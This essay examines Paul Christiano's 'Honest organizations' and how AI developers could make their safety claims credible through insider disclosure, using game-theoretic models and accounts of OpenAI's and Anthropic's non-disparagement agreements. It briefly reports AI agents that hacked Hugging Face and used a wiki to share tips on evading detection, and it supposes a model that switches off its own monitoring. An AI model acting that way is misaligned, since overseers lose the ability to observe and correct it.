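# Paul Christiano's "Honest organizations" and how an institution can make its honesty credible

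## Why it is hard to believe what an organization says about itself

In 2018 Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), published a short post called "Honest organizations". It is about the difficulty any company, charity or ministry has in being believed when it describes its own conduct. Outsiders usually cannot check the description, and an organization with something to hide would give much the same one. The post proposes that organizations commit themselves to honesty in ways that outsiders can check.

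AI developers have recently faced an acute form of this problem. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his company had tried to put caution before speed and that the whole industry should now slow down. By the end of the month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed the same four-point safety plan, centered on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

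Suppose one of the six does not intend to be careful. It would still have signed, because signing pleases the government, reassures customers, and is as easy at the time for a careless company as for a careful one. Economists call this kind of statement cheap talk. It is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true, so it proves little by itself.

Suppose a rival thinks, before the signing, that a given company is 50 percent likely to be careful. If careful and careless companies all sign, the signature should leave that estimate at 50 percent. If all the careful companies sign but only one in four careless ones does, because the others expect auditors to catch them, the estimate should rise to 80 percent. The same words are stronger evidence in the second case because a company that lies risks being caught. A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe, either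 because they would detect and penalize a breach or because the promisor cannot break it at all.

Amodei offered to let outside evaluators work permanently inside Anthropic and publish their findings without the company's editorial control, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company would do the same, ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Critics were not much reassured. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei may have been sincere, but listeners cannot tell from a statement whether it is sincere when self-interest would lead the speaker to say the same thing.

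### Why distrust makes rivals hurry

Distrust does harm even among companies that would all prefer to be careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explained why with a simple game between two developers. Each can keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety, or cut corners to go faster. Let *a* be what a company gets if both are careful, *b* what it gets if it alone is careful, *c* what it gets if it cuts corners while its rival is careful, and *d* what it gets if both cut corners. If the company puts the probability *p* on its rival being careful, then care pays when

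*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

If *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2, the left side is 4*p* and the right side is *p* + 2, so the company should be careful only if *p* is above two thirds. At 50 percent, it cuts corners. A rival that reasons the same way also cuts corners, and each gets 2 when both could have had 4. Evidence that raised *p* to 80 percent for both companies would have led them to be careful, but assurances without evidence don't change *p*.

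But trust is not enough in every race. If *c* rises to 5, cheating a careful rival is better than cooperating with it, and no value of *p* is high enough to make cooperation the better choice. Somebody then has to change the payoffs, for instance through liability or regulation. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield add that repeated dealings make cooperation more likely, since companies that will meet again have reason to build trust early and avoid retaliation. They also concede that real agreements are imprecise, and that a company may be unable to tell whether its rival is keeping one.

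OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a public summary of this work, recommended that companies earn trust by being open about what they spend on safety, working together on benchmarks and publicly committing to high standards. It also warned of spirals in which one company loses trust and stops cooperating, and others follow.

Public commitments have since held up poorly. According to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a third-party review found that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) reports that one developer's policy lets it lower its safety standards if a rival ships first.

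Amodei thinks competition can also encourage companies to take more care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. He says those companies then took more interest in the practice. That is a real incentive, but recruits can reward only the care they can see or have reason to believe is being taken.

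### Honesty, candor and integrity

Outsiders want honesty, candor, and integrity from an organization, though people often don't distinguish between them. Honesty means not saying what one believes is false and not trying to create false beliefs, so an honest speaker can still be mistaken. Candor goes further and means volunteering information that others would want. Integrity means acting in line with one's stated principles and promises, even when nobody is watching.

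Suppose a journalist asks a developer's spokesman whether the company tested a new model, before release, for its ability to help with cyberattacks. The company did not, and the spokesman knows this. If he answers yes, he is dishonest by any definition. If he answers that forty engineers spent four months testing the model, which is true, but leaves out that none of them looked at cyberattacks, he is also dishonest, because he chose a true statement in order to create a false belief. If he says that the company does not discuss which tests it runs, he is honest but not candid, because he withholds information without deceiving anyone. Whether he also acts with integrity depends on what the company has promised. If it promised to publish its test results, his refusal breaks that promise even though it is honest.

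In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, an open-source repository. Researchers later found that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode, in which agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki and used it to swap tips on evading detection, Nolan reports. The silence was a lapse of candor. Whether it was also dishonest depends on whether OpenAI meant the July disclosure to suggest that there was nothing else to tell, which outsiders cannot see. Disclosing more does not help much with this problem. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei's essay admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) singled out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

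### A rule for one person

Two years before the post on organizations, Christiano (2016) proposed a rule for individuals in *Integrity for consequentialists*. A consequentialist judges acts by their results, and so seems free to break a promise whenever breaking it would turn out better. Christiano still judges acts by their results, but when he considers an act, he imagines that choosing it causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who chooses it.

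Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and then he receives a more attractive invitation. An ordinary calculation weighs his pleasure against her inconvenience. Christiano's also counts what would have been lost if she had known, when he made the promise, that he would drop her for such an invitation. She would have hired movers, and the promise would have been useless. He made the promise so that she would rely on it, so this loss is usually large enough to decide the matter. If his child falls ill on Saturday morning, the result is different, because she would have accepted his help even knowing that he would cancel for that. The calculation counts an imagined effect of his decision on the past, which Christiano admits is strange in *Integrity for consequentialists*.

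An obvious objection is that some dishonest acts are unlikely to be discovered. Christiano answers that if the chance of catching a cheat is 5 percent rather than 50 percent, he expects people to react about ten times as strongly when they do catch him, so the expected penalty hardly falls. A rarely imposed punishment must be heavier to deter, each rare discovery is stronger evidence, and people think worse of someone who cheats when he expects to get away with it. A reader replied that people can seldom tell what odds a cheat thought he faced, and that they don't calculate how angry to be. That seems a fair criticism of the figure of ten, but a weaker one of the claim that people react more strongly to cheating that is harder to detect.

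This rule of integrity permits some lies. Christiano writes that if declining to answer a question would reveal the secret, he will probably lie, and that anyone who knows his rule could predict this. An organization could hardly make that exception, because outsiders could not trust its denials in just the cases where they most need them. Another reader suggested a better solution, which is to decline some harmless questions too, so that a refusal reveals nothing. Six years later Christiano still broadly endorsed the post, but he was less sure about the whole subject and more hesitant about retaliating against people who behave badly.

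In *Taking integrity literally* (2017), Ben Hoffman agreed that the rule explains why people keep their word to each other, but denied that it explains integrity of character. If someone hiding Anne Frank's family from the Nazis weighs what his neighbors would think of a person who does this, the rule seems to count against hiding them. Christiano replied that the person need only imagine revealing that he would act subversively if he were a dissident, not that he is one. Hoffman answered that this is no safer, since conformist regimes punish people for having their own principles, even people who agree with the regime. He concluded that the theory is "too leaky" to withstand peer pressure, because a group can push a person into anything by declaring it a mark of integrity.

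For Hoffman, integrity depends on how a mind is built. He used to tell friends he would arrive earlier than he did because he wanted to be on time. His estimates improved once he separated predicting when he would arrive from wanting to be on time. An organization could similarly separate the people who estimate a risk from those who gain from a low estimate. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022) observes that people trust an organization more if they think it avoids misconduct because misconduct is wrong than if they think it does so to protect its image.

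### Why an organization is not one large person

Christiano bases his case for the rule on the ways people form a view of someone: past dealings with him, dealings with others like him, his reputation, reasoning about what he would do, and the impression he makes in person. These are all evidence about an individual's character, but most of them are less reliable as evidence about a company. The staff who handled the past dealings may have left. A spokeswoman's manner is evidence about her rather than the company. The company does have a reputation, but when a lie comes out, the people who suffer the damage are those there at the time, who may not have told it. A board can also replace the chief executive who made a promise with one who never felt bound by it.

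Honesty also depends on what a speaker believes, and a company has no single mind that holds its beliefs. Suppose a tester finds that a model sometimes switches off its own monitoring, and reports a serious fault. Her manager, who has a launch date to meet, passes it on as an open issue. The press office hears that testing went well and says so in public. The press officer is sincere, and the manager would say that he had only summarized, but the public now believes something that one part of the company knew to be untrue.

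An organization may still be honest even if it has no mind of its own. Baddorf and McKay defend a theory on which groups can have virtues without collective minds. Judging an organization's honesty then means looking more at how it handles what its members know than at anyone's private sincerity.

An organization's members can also disagree in their judgments, and it has no single conscience to settle the dispute. Days before Amodei's essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". According to Nolan, several current Anthropic employees publicly supported him, including the safety lead Evan Hubinger. If Coxon and Amodei are both sincere, as they may be, it is hard to say what Anthropic believes about its own caution, let alone whether it reports that belief honestly.

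### Who should be watching

If an organization's own conscience cannot keep it honest, other people have to, and it matters who they are. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, sees accountability as the complement of integrity because it ensures that people do what they said they would. He sees a trade-off in the size of the audience that holds an organization accountable. A very large audience can hold it only to the crudest principles, the ones that everybody shares. Worse, somebody will misunderstand each public statement, so the organization says less, which causes more misunderstanding, until only its public relations department speaks and outsiders learn nothing. A very small or like-minded audience may not notice inconsistencies. Habryka would choose a small group, such as auditors or a nonprofit's board, that the organization trusts to examine its conduct closely and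 whose work a wider public can follow. He also warns that an audience that punishes every change of mind will teach people to cling to principles they no longer believe.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, likewise want AI companies to ask whom a disclosure is for and what decision it might inform. Under the arrangement described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has employee-like access and will publish the results of its risk assessments. This nearly matches Habryka's design, but it also raises his concern about closeness. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that skeptics in the industry point to financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic and consider them a "non-starter" for competitors. People who know enough to judge a frontier developer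 have often worked in or with one. Even a well-placed evaluator needs something definite to evaluate, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies seldom make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

However well an organization chooses its inner audience, everyone else will see less. Chana Messinger and Andrew Critch propose the onion test as a standard for what the outer audience may fairly expect. A person or organization passes if each layer hides the layers inside it without misleading people about them. Someone who rises through the ranks may learn new facts, but should not be shocked by the kind of facts they are. For example, a man who says he keeps his health private passes if he turns out to have gout, but fails if he was hiding a cocaine business.

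One reader objected to that example because everybody expects criminals to be discreet. The objection shows how much the test depends on what listeners already assume, a dependence Messinger and Critch accept. By this standard, Anthropic does well to announce that it withholds information that could help malicious actors, along with commercially sensitive details about computing power and training. The announcement gives outsiders fair warning that Anthropic might not disclose a training method, but not that it might not disclose an accident.

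Critch reports that he has told no lies since adopting the model in 2008, so he manages without Christiano's exception for cases where silence would reveal something. Messinger is more guarded, and guesses that too much attention to integrity will sometimes expose the existence of a secret one doesn't want to reveal. For an organization's critics, the model's greater weakness is that they are outside the onion. A careless developer can copy a careful one's labels word for word, and only people who have worked in the inner layers can tell whether the labels are accurate. Christiano's 2018 proposal starts with those people.

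## Christiano's proposal and the arguments for and against it

An organization can make the checkable commitment that Christiano's post proposes by leaving insiders free to reveal any dishonesty. Insiders are current or former members who can know whether the organization's statements are true. Below is a reconstruction of why such a commitment might work. Its premises, figures and objections do not come from the post.

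Suppose a developer announces that it tested a new model for dangerous abilities for three months before release. Outsiders cannot see the testing, but the testers know how long they worked, the engineers know when they handed the model over, and someone in the finance department knows what the testing cost. If it really lasted three weeks, perhaps twenty people can tell that the announcement is false. Suppose the company also publicly promises not to punish or sue any of them for saying so. If a year passes and none of them disputes the announcement, outsiders have some reason to believe it.

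Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. When an organization lies about something important, several insiders usually know.
2. Some of them would expose the lie if they were free to.
3. Outsiders know this.
4. Lying is therefore risky, and the insiders' silence is evidence that the organization is honest.

Insiders' silence is evidence of a company's honesty only if they are free to speak. If the company forbids its staff to speak, outsiders hear nothing whether it is lying or not. Lifting the ban may greatly harm a lying company but does little harm to an honest one, so a genuine offer to lift it is some evidence of honesty. The offer doesn't cover candor, so an honest company may still withhold information.

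### How likely a lie is to come out

Let *n* insiders know of a lie, and let each of them independently expose it with probability *p*. They all stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the lie comes out with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If twenty insiders each independently have a 5 percent chance of speaking, the chance that at least one exposes the lie is 64 percent. A company therefore runs a serious risk of exposure even if most of its employees are timid, as long as enough of them know about the lie.

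To see what silence is worth, imagine an outsider who is 30 percent suspicious of a statement, and assume for now that nobody ever denounces a true one. Out of a thousand such statements, 300 are false and 700 are true. The twenty insiders expose 192 of the false ones and miss 108. An outsider who has heard nothing is therefore looking at one of 808 statements, of which 108 are false, and his suspicion should fall to 13 percent. With fewer insiders, or more reluctant ones, it hardly moves:

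| Insiders who know | Chance that each speaks | Chance that the lie comes out | Suspicion after silence (30% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 13% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% | 27% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 26% |

The difference can change how another company behaves. In the game between two developers described earlier, with the payoffs that made trust matter, a company did better by taking care only if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. Suppose the company starts out 60 percent confident that its rival is careful, and twenty of the rival's insiders are free to speak but none disputes the rival's claim to be careful. If each insider had a 5 percent chance of exposing a false claim, the company's confidence rises to 81 percent and it takes care. If each had only a 1 percent chance, its confidence rises to 65 percent, just too low, and it cuts corners.

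For the organization itself, a lie pays only when the gain exceeds the chance of exposure times the loss that exposure would bring. With a 64 percent chance of exposure, a lie worth $10 million loses money on average if being caught would cost more than about $16 million. With an 18 percent chance, that threshold rises to about $55 million.

Reducing Suffering's *Why Honesty Is a Good Policy* lists news exposés, watchdog organizations, campaigns against dishonest companies and prosecution as sources of the loss. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano expected people to punish individuals more heavily when their cheating was hard to detect. If people punish organizations the same way, the loss will also be larger where exposure is less likely. But an organization cannot lose more than it has, so a company close to bankruptcy has little to fear from a scandal. A company that expects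 to be so far ahead in a year that it will not need anybody's trust also has little to fear.

The executive who tells the lie may also have left by the time it comes out. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) observe in *Truthful AI*, a study of how to limit falsehoods by AI systems, that companies lie less partly because employees who lie may be personally liable. Such liability matters here because it puts some of the loss on the person deciding whether to lie.

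Outsiders also have some control over the gain. Often a company gains from lying only by avoiding the reaction to the truth. If admitting to three weeks of testing would cost it $10 million in lost customers, the lie is worth $10 million. Customers and journalists can make lying less attractive by being lenient about admitted failures and harsh about concealed ones, even if no more insiders come forward.

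### Who knows, and who would speak

A company that plans to lie can try to let only a few people know. Cutting the number who know from twenty to three reduces the chance of exposure from 64 to 14 percent. This is often impossible for a lie about what the company has done, because many people did the work and somebody would have to falsify the records. A lie about what the chief executive intends is much easier to contain, since he may be the only person who knows. Insiders who are free to speak can therefore support a claim that testing took three months far better than a claim that the company would stop if a model proved dangerous.

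Large organizations can also divide knowledge unintentionally, so a tester who reported a serious fault may never read the press release that denied it. She is more likely to notice the contradiction if the company has made definite public statements about her own work. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) makes a similar point about published principles. It treats them as high-level claims that give employees, shareholders and governments a basis for monitoring what a developer does, and reports that more than 80 AI organizations had published some. How much this helps depends on the wording. "We take safety seriously" gives an employee nothing to check, unlike "three months of testing", which she can compare with her own calendar.

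People who know of a lie may still keep quiet. Boise State University's *The Whistleblowing Paradox* (2026) describes an organization with an expensive reporting system where an internal audit found several instances of misconduct that someone should have flagged much earlier. An outsider who took the lack of reports as proof of good conduct would have been wrong. The paper argues that reporting on colleagues or superiors remains risky whatever the formal protections, and that reporting systems work well only under specific conditions that most organizations fail to create.

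A company can make its people even more reluctant to expose a lie by hiring for loyalty, or by paying them in shares that would lose value in a scandal. But misjudging a single insider can greatly weaken this defense. If nineteen of the twenty insiders are each 1 percent likely to speak and the twentieth is 50 percent likely, the lie comes out 59 percent of the time. The company has to judge all twenty correctly, and they have to stay loyal even if it later passes them over for promotion.

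Outsiders can try to make speaking out more attractive. *AI and integrity* suggests an annual prize of perhaps $100,000 for someone in AI who has borne a personal cost to maintain their integrity. The judges would be people who have shown integrity themselves, and a team would investigate the candidates. If the prize raised each insider's chance of speaking out from 1 to 2 percent, the chance of exposure would rise from 18 to 33 percent. The effect may be smaller, because one prize a year, which nobody can count on winning, is a small inducement to someone who stands to lose a career.

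A more serious difficulty is that insiders do not decide independently. They work for the same managers, and they all saw what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose that in four companies out of five the atmosphere keeps everyone silent, and that in the fifth each insider is 25 percent likely to speak. The average insider is still 5 percent likely to speak, as before, but the lie now comes out 20 percent of the time instead of 64. A thousand more witnesses would not raise that figure, because in most companies they would all stay silent. When nobody speaks, an outsider who doesn't know which sort of company it is can lower his suspicion only from 30 to 26 percent.

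Extra witnesses can even make exposure less likely. Imagine that each insider wants the lie to come out, and would expose it if she were the only one who knew, but that speaking would cost her half of what its exposure is worth to her. She would much prefer a colleague to do it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If exposure is worth *b* to her and speaking costs *c*, she gets *b* − *c* by speaking, and by waiting she gets *b* if at least one of the other *n* − 1 insiders speaks. When all of them reason in the same way, they settle at the point where speaking and waiting are equally good, which is where

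(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*

If *c*/*b* is one half and there are two insiders, each has a 50 percent chance of speaking, and the lie is exposed 75 percent of the time. With twenty insiders, each has a 3.6 percent chance of speaking, and the lie is exposed only 52 percent of the time. An organization that wants outsiders to trust it might therefore do better to give a few named people the duty of contradicting false statements than to tell everyone that they are allowed to.

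### Secrets and false accusations

Every organization may properly keep some things secret, such as customers' data or weaknesses in its security, and insiders can be free to reveal dishonesty without being free to reveal these. For example, an insider can say that the testing lasted three weeks without revealing how the tests work.

In harder cases, refusing to answer would itself reveal the secret, so one of Christiano's readers suggested declining some harmless questions too. *Meta-Honesty* argues that this cannot work if done with full consistency, which would mean always refusing to confirm or deny, whether or not there is anything to conceal. There are too many possible situations in which one would have wanted to conceal something. A company that followed the rule strictly would have to refuse any question it might have wished to avoid in other circumstances, which would cover nearly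 everything outsiders want to know, including how long it tested its model.

A narrower promise is more practical. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* develops one for a different relationship, between AI companies and the AI systems they study. Researchers constantly put these systems in made-up situations, so a system has good reason to doubt any offer it receives. One proposal is for a company to publish a particular string of text and never deceive an AI when that string is present. The company could still use invented scenarios elsewhere. According to the essay, such a policy should be credible, allow the other party to work out when it applies, and leave room for falsehoods that are very important for safety.

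A company could do something similar with the public by marking its statements about safety testing as covered by the promise and leaving statements about its security arrangements and business negotiations unmarked. Its insiders would then know which falsehoods they were free to expose. But people would have reason to trust the company's unmarked statements less than before, and they might wonder why a particular statement had no mark.

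False accusations harm the people accused and also make accusations weaker evidence. Insiders may misunderstand what they saw, or want revenge. Suppose each of the twenty insiders has a 5 percent chance of denouncing a false statement, as before, and a 1 percent chance of denouncing a true one. Then 18 percent of true statements will draw an accusation. An accusation should raise outsiders' suspicion that a statement is false from 30 percent to 60 percent, which is far from proof. Silence remains nearly as informative as before, since it should lower their suspicion to 16 percent, compared with 13 percent when insiders never denounce true statements.

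The effect on the company's incentives is greater. If outsiders punish every accusation, an honest company is punished 18 percent of the time and a lying one 64 percent. Honesty then reduces the company's risk of punishment by only 46 percentage points, and the $10 million lie pays unless an accusation would cost the company at least about $22 million. Outsiders can restore most of the lost incentive to be honest by investigating before they punish. This is easier when the accuser can point to a record, such as the dates of a test said to have lasted three weeks.

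The policy could also make employees more guarded with one another. *Conspiracy of Silence versus Moral Freedom* describes a whistleblowing procedure as shifting the power of surveillance from senior management to all of a company's employees. People who think that any colleague may report them are likely to write less down and voice fewer doubts. Fewer of them will then know when the company lies, which weakens the policy because it depends on that knowledge. Limiting the policy to the organization's public statements should reduce this danger, because nobody would have grounds to report a careless remark in a meeting.

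### When the organization believes its own falsehoods

Insiders cannot expose a lie if the managers believe what they are saying. Managers who have persuaded themselves that three weeks of testing was plenty are mistaken, not deceptive, when they say so, and their staff may well share the mistake. Christiano (2018) reviewed a book about this kind of self-deception in *The elephant in the brain*. The book argues that our brains are built to serve our own interests while hiding the fact.

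A company can arrive at a convenient falsehood even if none of its managers deceives himself. Evans and colleagues describe the "lies" of AI systems as falsehoods that are actively selected for, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The same description fits some companies. If a company promotes the managers who write reassuring reports and the worried ones leave, then after a few years it will issue reassuring statements that everyone left in charge sincerely believes.

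People who lost an internal argument offer some protection against dishonesty, particularly after they have left. But they can usually say only that the company is wrong, and every honest organization has members who think that. Jacob Coxon, for example, complained that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He may be right, but his complaint does not show that either company has said anything it doesn't believe.

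Some cases fall between lying and self-deception. Christiano (2018), in *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating*, points out that people who want others to think well of their judgment have a motive to misreport their beliefs and to change them too slowly. For example, a developer might put the risk of a serious accident at 1 percent. After a bad test result, its staff privately think 10 percent is more accurate, but the company announces 2 percent, then 4 percent the next quarter, then 7. Each revision looks like a prudent response to new evidence, but the company believed none of these figures when it published them. Insiders who are free to speak can expose this dishonesty, provided that somebody wrote down the internal estimate.

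### Whether outsiders can know that the policy is real

The argument requires outsiders to know that insiders are free to speak, but they mostly have to take the company's word for it. A company can announce the policy and then quietly make life difficult for anyone who uses it. If outsiders think there is a 50 percent chance that the policy is a sham, and that a sham would stop all disclosure, the silence of twenty insiders lowers their suspicion only from 30 percent to 23 percent, rather than to 13 percent. The drop should be even smaller, because companies with something to hide are the most likely to run a sham, and if all dishonest companies do, silence is no evidence of honesty.

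*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) doubts that credible commitments are the right thing to look for. Everybody would like the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of keeping it, and work on AI is often too complex for outsiders to tell whether a developer has kept one. Outsiders may also lack the power to demand commitments. The paper recommends also looking at the signals that organizations give off in their ordinary work.

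Outsiders can see some evidence of employees' freedom to speak, such as whether they criticize the company under their own names and whether they still work there a year later. By that standard, several Anthropic employees' public support for Coxon is better evidence than any announcement that staff may speak, though endorsing an opinion takes less courage than revealing a fact their employer has denied.

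Outsiders could also question insiders instead of waiting for a volunteer. An auditor could pick three insiders and question each in private. If each is 30 percent likely to tell the truth about a lie when asked directly, the auditor will learn of it 66 percent of the time, slightly more often than if twenty people were each 5 percent likely to come forward unprompted. The insiders can also tell the auditor whether they feel free to speak, which the company cannot establish by announcing it.

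The company can also make its promise harder to withdraw. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* notes that organizations can take on legally binding internal commitments, and a promise that employees could enforce in court would be worth more than a line in a handbook. But it would be worth little if those employees had also signed a contract forbidding them to criticize the company.

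## Whether employees of AI companies can expose a false statement

Even if no contract stops an employee from exposing a lie, she may keep quiet because she expects to lose her job or knows of nobody who would both believe her and act. There is little systematic evidence on how employees of AI companies weigh these risks, but economists have studied who exposes fraud at large companies in general.

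### Who exposes fraud in other industries

In the 2007 draft of *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced who revealed each reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 19 percent of the frauds, industry regulators 16 percent, the media and auditors 14 percent each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, only 6 percent. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules after Enron collapsed, people with an explicit duty to look for fraud found only 35 percent of the cases. Afterwards they found slightly more than half.

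Employees evidently matter. They revealed 19 percent of the frauds in the sample, but the sample contains only frauds that somebody revealed, so 19 percent is not the chance that employees will expose a given fraud. If two hundred frauds stayed hidden for every hundred that came out, employees revealed about 6 percent of the total.

Most employees who speak out seem to lose by it, according to a draft paper by Dyck and colleagues quoted in Business Ethics' *Who detects corporate fraud?* (2010). The exception is employees who can bring a *qui tam* suit, in which a person with evidence that somebody has cheated the government may keep part of the money recovered. The draft found that these rewards affected detection without producing more frivolous suits, and a later version reported that money helps explain why employees come forward, while concern for reputation mostly does not. These findings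 should reassure anyone who fears that rewards will attract false accusations, but an employee who reveals that her AI company tested a model for three weeks instead of three months can seldom expect a reward unless the lie also cheated the government or investors.

An employee's risk also depends on whom she tells first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, reports in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that about 75 percent of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first raised the matter inside their company. It also reports that people who did so account for 95 percent of the retaliation cases that the SEC has documented. If the 75 percent held for all whistleblowers, those who began internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the regulator. This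 ratio is only a rough guide because the two figures describe different groups, but a higher risk for those who begin internally makes sense, since a manager can't punish someone for a complaint he doesn't know about.

### What former OpenAI employees could not say

From at least 2017, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. The company threatened to take back their vested equity (shares they had already earned) or make it unsellable if they refused. Those who signed became personally liable, without limit, for any harm they later did to its finances or reputation. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who revealed the terms in May 2024, wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it (quoted in Willison, 2024).

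*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. Most people would find that hard, and a lie is much less likely to come out when every insider who knows of it faces the same threat.

In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Sam Altman apologized and wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. The first point is weaker than it looks, because the company would not need to carry out a threat that kept everyone quiet. Whether Altman knew about the provision is hard to judge. Vox later reported that his signature was on documents giving the company broad power over employees' equity,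 but chief executives sometimes sign documents they haven't read closely.

Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity, and released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Before this, a former employee who had signed could not safely call the company careless or even explain why she was silent. If OpenAI released her, she could do both, but she still could not publish confidential information. The company may regard a fact she learned at work, such as "we tested the model for three weeks", as confidential, and Christiano's proposal needs employees to be free to state such facts as well as opinions like "the company is careless".

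For years, outsiders had also wrongly taken the silence of former OpenAI employees as a good sign. Many of those employees had signed agreements to stay silent and to keep the agreements themselves secret.

### The right to warn and the complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to accept four principles. A company would not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding vested benefits. It would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent body with relevant expertise. It would let employees raise such concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information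 about risks after other channels had failed.

The fourth demand is closest to what Christiano's proposal requires, since it would cover the tester's three weeks. But the letter concerns risk, while Christiano's post concerns dishonesty. Only the letter's demands would cover an employee who revealed a real danger that her company had never denied, and only his proposal would cover one who exposed a lie about sales figures.

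Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted how few specific allegations accompanied the letter. Kokotajlo made only one, in a newspaper article about the group. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The signatories may have known of nothing worse, or they may have known of something that confidentiality agreements still prevented them from describing. The letter did not change what anyone was permitted to say, so outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

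A month later, the argument turned to what employees could tell the government. One or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, and on July 1 they wrote to its chairman asking him to investigate. They alleged that the company's agreements made employees waive federal whistleblower rights, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). The agreements also appeared to require employees to get permission before going to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, though OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar such disclosures. Senator Chuck Grassley, who received the letter, told the Associated Press that OpenAI's practices seemed to have a "chilling effect" on employees' right to speak up and be paid for it.

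If the allegation was right, an employee who wanted to report a lie lawfully and privately would have had to tell the company first. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), anyone who works there may now report to a regulator, the police or Congress without notifying the company in advance. The policy classes unauthorized disclosures to third parties, "including media leaks", as misconduct.

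### The concealed agreements at Anthropic

That summer Oliver Habryka wrote that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied on the same forum that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said it had been removing these terms since June 1 because they conflicted with its mission. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that he regretted that some earlier agreements had been unclear about this.

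Habryka replied that the agreements he had seen clearly and explicitly required secrecy, and he asked whether McCandlish's statement was simply a lie. People who had signed agreements then joined in, including Neel Nanda, who had worked at Anthropic for six months and left in mid-2022. He confirmed that he had signed a concealed agreement in return for a cash payment. He had no equity to lose, and in hindsight he thought he had undervalued being able to speak freely. Anthropic released him from both the ban on criticism and the duty of secrecy when he asked. In a second reply, McCandlish wrote that the company was not denying that it had offered confidential agreements, and that it would continue to honor obligations such as those in mutual agreements.

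Anthropic's terms were much milder than OpenAI's, but the effect on outsiders was similar. Before the exchange, someone like Nanda could neither criticize Anthropic nor say that he had promised not to. Afterwards he could say that he had signed the agreement and, once released from it, could criticize the company.

The episode is also a small test of Christiano's idea. A company representative publicly made a statement that was at best misleading about what the old agreements required. Insiders who were by then free to discuss the agreements contradicted him, and he clarified. This correction worked because the insiders had each read their own contract and took little risk by describing it. It might not have worked for a statement about a dangerous model, where the facts are confidential and an insider's career may depend on discretion. The employees who had signed also came forward in public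 only after an outsider, Habryka, had raised the subject.

### What the companies' own policies allow

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2025) began a campaign in July 2025 for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI was the only leading developer that had already done so, and it had acted after the scandal over its exit agreements. More than 35 signatories joined the campaign. Transformer reported that one company, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

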